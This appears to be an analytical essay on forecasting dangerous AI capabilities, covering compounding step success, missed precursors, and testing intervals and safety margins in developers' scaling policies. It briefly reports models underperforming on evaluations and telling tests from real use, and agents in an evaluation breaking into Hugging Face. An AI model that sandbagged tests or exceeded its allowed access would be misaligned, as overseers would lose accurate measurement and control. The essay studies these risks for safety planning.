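Suppose a harmful task has ten steps and a model has the same chance p of completing each one. If failures are independent, the model's chance of finishing the task is p¹⁰, by the same reasoning as for exact match on a ten-token answer.

| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task | Expected finished runs out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 70% | 3% | 1.4 |
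| 80% | 11% | 5 |
| 90% | 35% | 17 |
| 95% | 60% | 30 |
| 99% | 90% | 45 |

Increasing the success rate on each step from 80 to 95 percent raises the success rate on the whole task from 11 to 60 percent. In the made-up scaling curve at the start, every doubling of compute multiplied the odds of success by four. If the odds on each step grew at that rate, this improvement would take about six months.

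One reply is that developers can measure the success rate on each step, which rises first. A model that passes each step half the time finishes only about one run in a thousand, so a short test of the whole task will almost certainly record no successes. The 50 percent step scores would be hard to overlook, and on the same assumptions they would appear 11 months before the model reached 95 percent per step.

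Success on the whole task is also a matter of degree. METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the tasks models could finish 80 percent of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could finish half the time. If the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every seven months, models would succeed at a given task half the time 14 to 18 months before they succeed 80 percent of the time. This gap gives useful warning if an attacker gets only one chance, but not if the attacker can keep trying.

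Step scores become less informative as they approach 100 percent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s, again assuming independent errors:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, while one that succeeds 99.5 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 138. A tester who ran one step 100 times would expect one failure from the first model and half a failure from the second, and could not tell them apart. If a harmful project had hundreds of steps, the step scores could look saturated while the danger was still growing quickly.

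### When the steps do not multiply

The reply works only if developers know the steps, can test them, and can predict how the results combine. Barak doubts that people can always divide a task into steps before anyone has solved it. A model may also find a route that nobody listed, which is why milestone estimates were too low on most of the tasks Højmark and colleagues studied.

Whether failures are independent matters as much here as it does for exact match. If they are not, an average success rate of 95 percent per step could mean a success rate anywhere from 50 to 95 percent on the whole task.

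Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task in which a model looks up the value of a word in a list and adds it to a running total. Qwen3-32B did the first step almost perfectly, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below half within 15 steps. If it had stayed 99 percent accurate at each step, that chance would still have been 86 percent after 15 steps. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier steps, models made more errors later, and larger models were no more resistant. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem.

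Steps can also become harder because there are more of them. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on graduate-level science questions it had answered correctly in all three of its earlier attempts. When they put ten of these questions in one prompt, its accuracy on each fell by about 7 percentage points. If a drop like that took each of ten steps from 99 to 92 percent, the chance of getting all ten right would fall from 90 to 43 percent. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to an implicit budget for reasoning. In a typical case, a model given ten questions did only about 29 percent as much reasoning on each as it did when given one.

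Those questions were unrelated, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) found a similar effect within single tasks. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop.

Testers cannot learn this from scores for whole tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's risk of failure stays constant through a task. He later abandoned the idea because the risk seemed to fall as tasks went on. Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern even if the risk is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50 percent risk of failure in each hour of work and the rest carry a 10 percent risk. Across all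 tasks, 30 percent of attempts fail in the first hour, but only 24 percent of the remaining attempts fail in the second, because many attempts at the hard tasks have already failed. Testers who want to know how hard a step is in practice have to score it inside the full task, at fixed checkpoints.

Testing steps separately therefore tends to make a model look closer to finishing a task than it is. Overestimating a model is the safer mistake, but its performance on the whole task could still jump if a developer finds a way to prevent the loss of accuracy that comes from doing the steps together. In the running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn without writing out its reasoning, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 completed more than 100. Much smaller models do a single step almost perfectly, so a test of single steps would probably have shown little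 difference between V3 and R1.

The hardest case for the reply is a task for which the model lacks one skill. Suppose a model passes each of nine steps 99 percent of the time and always fails the tenth. Its average pass rate across the steps is 89 percent, but it never completes the task. If the next model passes the tenth step 95 percent of the time, the average rises by less than 10 points, while the success rate on the whole task rises from 0 to 87 percent. Developers should therefore track the pass rate on the weakest step rather than the average.

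Something like this may have happened in the novice laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues found that participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than those without it. They were ahead at every monitored step except finishing the molecular cloning task, where the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences. A later model that got the sequences right might help novices much more, even if it were no better at anything else. Dividing the task into steps would show which skill to monitor, but that skill could still appear abruptly.

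Looking only for outstanding skills would also be a mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that several moderate abilities may be enough for effective action when someone combines them in a suitable workflow.

### Four ways to miss a warning

A developer could be surprised because no precursor existed, because nobody measured it, because nobody knew what it implied about harm, or because the model scored below its real ability. The evidence for these explanations differs a lot.

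In at least one case, people failed to measure a precursor in time. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters predicted when a model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most expected this after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then made the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025. The median expert had put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if a model reached this level.

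The test itself could have given some warning, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored higher than the average expert by February. The forecasters were predicting a test score, and the example does not show that a dangerous ability arrived unnoticed.

The laboratory trial shows that people who have the scores but do not know how they relate to harm can forecast badly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 27 percent of novices with AI would complete the three core tasks, but 5 percent did. Virologists, who presumably knew the steps best, were further off, with a median forecast of 40 percent. Forecasters with strong track records were closer, at 16 percent.

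In one survey, people greatly underestimated how quickly models would improve at a virology test, and in the other they greatly overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory. Better forecasts of test scores would not have corrected the second mistake. The trial's results lowered the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

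Weak elicitation is also well documented, for example in the cyber tasks that models solved only with larger token budgets. Safeguards now add to the problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some prompts outside testers sent to Claude Fable 5 were refused, and others were automatically rerouted to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who counted the refusals as failures, or did not notice the switch, would have underestimated Claude Fable 5.

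OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some tests to get an upper bound on capability, according to a system card passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. This is cautious, but it can make scores jump without a jump in capability. If one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 10, it scores 50, while a successor that answers 30 correctly and refuses 40 scores 70.

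A model might also do worse because it recognizes a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that models have underperformed on evaluations in experiments. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, though this had only modest effects on its behavior. None of this shows that a real assessment missed a dangerous ability because the model held back. If a model did hold back, dividing the task into steps would not help, because it could fail the steps too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists ways of inferring suppressed abilities as a research topic.

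### Looking for a case with no precursor

A dangerous ability could in theory arrive without a precursor, but the best candidates from frontier models had one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores, but earlier models had already been completing more and more steps on the cyber ranges. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, scored 100 percent on ExploitBench and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, but its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already scored 78.5 and 30.3 percent.

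Small models come closer to crossing a threshold without a measurable precursor. In the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, single-layer networks never learned to add longer numbers than they had trained on, however wide the networks were. Their perfect scores on numbers of the trained lengths therefore could not be used to predict whether they could add longer ones. In deeper networks, though, the share of successful runs rose gradually, so repeated training could have given warning. A developer that trains only one large model would fail to measure this precursor, but the precursor would still exist.

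Failing to find a precursor is also weak evidence that there was none. In Howe's 30 small transformers, slight early improvement at copying repeated text was almost no help in predicting when the full ability would arrive, and a threshold on training loss gave a median warning of only 50 steps. Someone with only those measurements would have thought the ability arrived almost without warning, yet the attention component inside the network gave 975 steps of warning. Howe found that the component also came first in OLMo-2, a public language model. It was present after 1 billion training tokens, when the ability was still absent, and the ability had appeared by the checkpoint at 21 billion.

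To show that a dangerous ability had appeared without a measurable precursor, researchers would have to go back and test models saved earlier. The last model that failed would need to be very close to the first that succeeded, with perhaps half the compute and the same training method. It would have to fail the missing step in thousands of attempts, even with hints or after fine-tuning on the task. Its partial-credit scores and its loss on correct solutions would have to be no better than those of much smaller models, and runs with other random seeds would have to fail too. Researchers would also have to understand how the successful model did the task and find no part of that mechanism in the earlier one.

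Even this would show only that no known method could have given warning, though that would still be a serious problem for a safety team. The jump from Sol to Astra on the Zero Energy cyber range falls far short of this standard, because Sol could already carry out some complete attacks in another test.

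## Setting test frequency and safety margins

A precursor gives warning only if a developer measures it in time and sets the alarm threshold low enough. The leading developers have written rules for both. Their early rules specified multiples of compute and numbers of months, but the developers have since removed most of those numbers.

### Triggers based on effective compute

Effective compute includes gains from better algorithms and data as well as extra computing power. If a new model uses three times as much compute as the last one, and its better algorithm needs only half as much compute to get the same results, effective compute has grown sixfold.

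In 2024, either a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress was enough to trigger new tests at Google. The company estimated that a model with six times the effective compute would be only 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the rule of thumb that training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. If both grow by the same factor, a sixfold increase in compute raises each by the square root of six, or about 2.4.

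Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that from October 2024 the company required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic needed a time limit as well as a compute limit because post-training can raise scores a great deal while using little compute.

How often a compute trigger is reached depends on the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year, the equivalent of two years' growth at the original pace. The table shows how long various increases would take at each pace.

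| Increase in effective compute | Time at 9-fold growth a year | Time at 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 4 times | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

Anthropic's six-month limit would come before its fourfold trigger at the slower pace, but after it at the faster one. The main advantage of a compute trigger is that it brings the next test forward when progress speeds up, which a fixed schedule does not. But the developer must be able to measure effective compute, and scaling laws fitted to pretraining loss are little help in estimating gains from reinforcement learning or better tools.

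The early rules also set a margin. Google wanted warning tests that a model would pass before it came within a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. That margin equaled the gap between tests, so a model could narrowly fail the warning tests in one round and reach the critical level by the next, leaving no time to respond. To deal with this, Google promised to pause development or deployment if safeguards were not ready, or to take other steps such as running more precise tests.

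Anthropic's first policy also used a sixfold buffer. If a developer tests at every fourfold increase, a sixfold buffer leaves at least a 1.5-fold increase after the alarm, which takes about two months at ninefold annual growth.

### What the 2026 policies kept

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say precisely how wide a buffer should be. Its current policy has no compute trigger either, and Google's current framework no longer gives a number of months or a multiple of compute. The table compares the early rules with those of 2026.

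| Company | Early rule | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Test every 6 times effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | Assess each new frontier model before its first external release, and check later versions after post-training |
| Anthropic | Assess every 4 times effective compute or 6 months of post-training improvements | Publish a risk report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models |
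| OpenAI | Forecast risks to gain lead time for safeguards | Test before deployment, with lighter tests at "trigger points" and a check every 6 months on whether to update the model's safety report |

The early OpenAI rule comes from the company's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI wanted to predict how risks would evolve so that it could "develop lead times on safety and security measures". OpenAI also said it would stop developing any model that remained above its "high" risk level after mitigation.

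Most of the new rules tie testing to events, such as a release or the end of a training run. This suits an industry where a new training method can matter more than a larger model. It also makes releasing an untested model harder. But if a rule requires testing only before release, the test can come too late for a model that employees are already using. Google requires its full assessment before the first external release, but may skip it for a release to a few trusted testers if it considers the risk acceptable.

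Some harm can occur well before release, as when agents in one of OpenAI's own evaluations broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Anthropic's policy also covers some internal models, requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, however long that takes.

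Google has kept its alert thresholds and may lower them, or test more often, if progress is so fast that its buffer is no longer adequate. It may also raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it decides the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible when the first threshold was too cautious. But Google doesn't publish the size of the buffer, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was correcting the threshold or making an excuse.

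The rules also change quickly. Google's framework went through four editions in 23 months (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. A developer can reasonably revise a rule that no longer works, but people who relied on the old rule then have to check whether the new one still protects them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz considers flexibility the basic design principle of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and argues that the rewrite broke promises that people had based important decisions on.

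### Legal duties

Governments have since made parts of these voluntary policies compulsory. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes company policies as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with California's law and with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI must update a model's safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further post-training, has seriously undermined its case for accepting the risk. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

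Between full assessments, OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have changed. The second trigger is a little circular, because a developer often needs a test to find out that the risks have changed. The six-month check is a firmer commitment, but six months is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

OpenAI also says it applies "appropriate safety margins", but it doesn't say how large they are or by when it expects a model to reach the next risk level. The document is a public summary, so the full version may contain both. Outsiders can check that OpenAI has a process, but without these details they can't check whether it leaves enough time.

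The US state laws rely heavily on disclosure. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that California requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. Publishing a framework lets outsiders compare a developer's promises with its actions. Incident reports can warn other developers, but only after something has gone wrong.

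### How wide a margin should be

A developer can calculate a margin from the same unlucky case. Its model scores just below the alarm at one test and crosses it the next day. The developer finds out only at the next test, and then needs time to put safeguards in place. The ability keeps growing throughout, so the alarm has to be this far below the dangerous level:

margin = growth rate × (test interval + response time) + measurement error

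Measurement error here means how far a test score might fall below the model's true ability. Response time includes running the test and interpreting the results.

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year. A developer that tests every three months and needs three months to respond has to allow for six months of growth, or 7 points. If the test might also understate the model's score by 3 points, the margin should be 10 points. The table gives the margin, before any allowance for test error, for several combinations of testing interval and response time.

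| Growth a year | Test interval | Response time | Margin before error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 3 months | 3 months | 7 points |
| 28 points | 3 months | 3 months | 14 points |
| 14 points | 1 month | 3 months | 4.7 points |
| 14 points | 3 months | 1 month | 4.7 points |
| 14 points | 6 months | 3 months | 10.5 points |
| 14 points | 3 months | 9 months | 14 points |

The growth rate is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, because a developer has to predict the future rate from past scores. A developer using the rate from before reasoning models, 5.5 points a year, would have set a margin of less than 3 points before adding an allowance for error. The best score then rose by 10 points in seven months.

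The right rate may also differ between companies. METR's plausible range for the speedup at Anthropic, from 1.3 to 3 times, would widen a 7-point margin to between 9 and 21 points. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", so Google has less reason to widen its margin. An index of general ability is also only a stand-in for dangerous skills, and a margin based on it will be too narrow if a dangerous skill is growing faster than the average.

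When a capability grows by repeated doubling, such as the length of task a model can finish, the safety margin is a ratio. Over six months, task length grows by a factor of 1.8 if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 3.2 if it doubles every 3.6 months. If a developer would worry about a model that could finish a 40-hour cyber task, the alarm should be set at about 22 hours in the first case and 13 hours in the second, before any allowance for error. The 22-hour alarm would have needed harder tests than METR had in May 2026, when it could measure reliably only up to 16 hours.

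### Turning a forecast's reach into time

Forecasts can add to the warning if they reach far enough. Researchers usually describe a forecast's reach as a multiple of compute, and the conversion to time is

months of warning = 12 × log(reach) / log(annual growth in compute)

Researchers have predicted how much training compute a model needs to begin passing a test by fine-tuning models that still fail it and were trained with at most about a quarter of that compute. Predicting a fourfold increase ahead gives 12 months of warning if a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, and about seven months if it grows tenfold. A developer that needs nine months to respond would be ready three months early in the first case and almost two months late in the second.

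Both figures assume that compute grows in small steps. If the developer's next training run uses ten times as much compute as its last, the forecast, which covers models only up to four times as large, provides no warning about the next model, even if the average growth rate over several years is modest.

The developer could regain some warning time by testing during the run. A run with ten times the compute passes the fourfold point when it is 40 percent complete. If the run takes 100 days at a steady speed, 60 days of training remain at that point, plus the time for post-training. A checkpoint from the middle of a run may perform worse than a finished model trained with the same compute, so the test should allow for some improvement. If safeguards take 90 days to build, the developer may also have to pause the run or delay the release.

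### Testing more often

Frequent testing reduces only one part of the margin. In the example with 14 points of growth a year, a developer that tested continuously would still need 3.5 points to cover a three-month response, plus the error.

Testing more often can also increase measurement error. Anthropic moved from a three-month schedule to a six-month one because the shorter interval forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods. Under the formula, which is only a rough guide here, testing every three months instead of six reduces the margin needed by 3.5 points. If rushing adds more than that to the measurement error, the developer ends up less safe.

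More tests also produce more false alarms. Suppose each test has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm. A developer that tests every three months then has a 19 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and one that tests monthly has a 46 percent chance. The developer that tests monthly could require two alarms in a row before acting, but this would delay its response to a real alarm by another month.

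Google and OpenAI both allow frequent light tests with less frequent full assessments. This works only if the light tests detect changes in the ability that matters. For example, if Anthropic had used its 33 biology questions to decide whether to repeat its uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, it would have seen no reason to repeat the trial and would have missed a considerable rise in uplift.

Running a weak test more often does not make it more sensitive. In the made-up scaling curve from the beginning, a model with a sixth of the dangerous amount of compute succeeds 2.7 percent of the time. On a test with fifty questions, it has about a one in four chance of scoring zero. A sixfold margin is therefore not much use with that test, because it relies on detecting a success rate that the test often misses. Adding questions would help a good deal.

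Poor elicitation is harder to fix because it can push every result in the same direction. Moving from quarterly to monthly tests would shorten the gap between tests by two months, but using simple tools made one of Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts almost two years later. A developer that kept those tools would repeat the larger error in every monthly test.

OpenAI's framework sensibly treats the result of a single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may later find better tools and prompts. The company still has to decide how far above that bound the real ability might be. For tests that rely on a simple setup, this gap should probably account for most of the safety margin.

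### The costs of acting early

A wide margin protects against fast progress and bad measurements, but it can also trigger restrictions before they are needed. Suppose scores are rising 14 points a year, and a developer sets a 14-point margin because it fears that rate will double. If the rate stays the same, the model will cross the alarm threshold a year before it reaches the dangerous level. If safeguards take three months to build, users will live with the restrictions for up to nine months longer than necessary.

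OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of how much time and compute a response can take. After the break-in at Hugging Face and the first signs of critical cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with a significant number of other research jobs. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 percent as much compute as the model activity it monitored.

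Those burdens came from a warning that proved correct by OpenAI's own standard. A false alarm could be just as burdensome until the company recognized it.

Waiting for certainty delays safeguards. OpenAI began to monitor all of Astra's work with tools once it could not rule out a Critical rating. Waiting for OpenAI's confirmation would have delayed this monitoring by 25 days.

Precautionary safeguards, like those for biology in 2025, take this idea further. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that by December of that year, OpenAI was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk. If the safeguards are in place when the alarm goes off, the response time in the formula falls to zero. With 14 points of growth a year and a three-month test interval, the margin, before any allowance for error, drops from 7 points to 3.5.

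This works best when developers know which safeguards they will need and can apply them to a narrow set of requests. Filters for dangerous biology meet both conditions fairly well, although Anthropic's blocked too many harmless requests at first. It works less well for abilities that are useful in ordinary work, such as finding flaws in software, which most security teams want a model to do.

### Responding faster

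Cutting the response time from three months to one saves as many points as cutting the test interval by the same amount, and it doesn't require rushing tests, so it is usually the better place to start. A developer can build filters and decide who has authority to stop a release long before a model makes either necessary.

OpenAI's new monitoring rules are an example of decisions made in advance. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. These rules protect against an incident in progress, but defenses against theft of a model's parameters take much longer to set up. A developer therefore needs separate margins for safeguards that it can switch on in an hour and those that take a year to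 build.

Interim measures can cover part of the gap. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, if the company could not put its ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means until they were ready. For example, it could limit who used the model, which takes less time than building a reliable filter.

A pause is the strongest interim measure because the developer's own models stop improving while it builds safeguards, so growth during the response falls to zero in the formula. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The 2026 policy commits it to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other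 cases.

Anthropic's reason is that if one company pauses, developers with weaker protections will set the pace. This is a serious objection if the threat comes from whichever model an attacker can get most easily, since a competitor could reach the dangerous level during the pause. It is much weaker when the danger comes from a developer's own unreleased model, as it did at Hugging Face, because a pause then removes the risk whatever other companies do.
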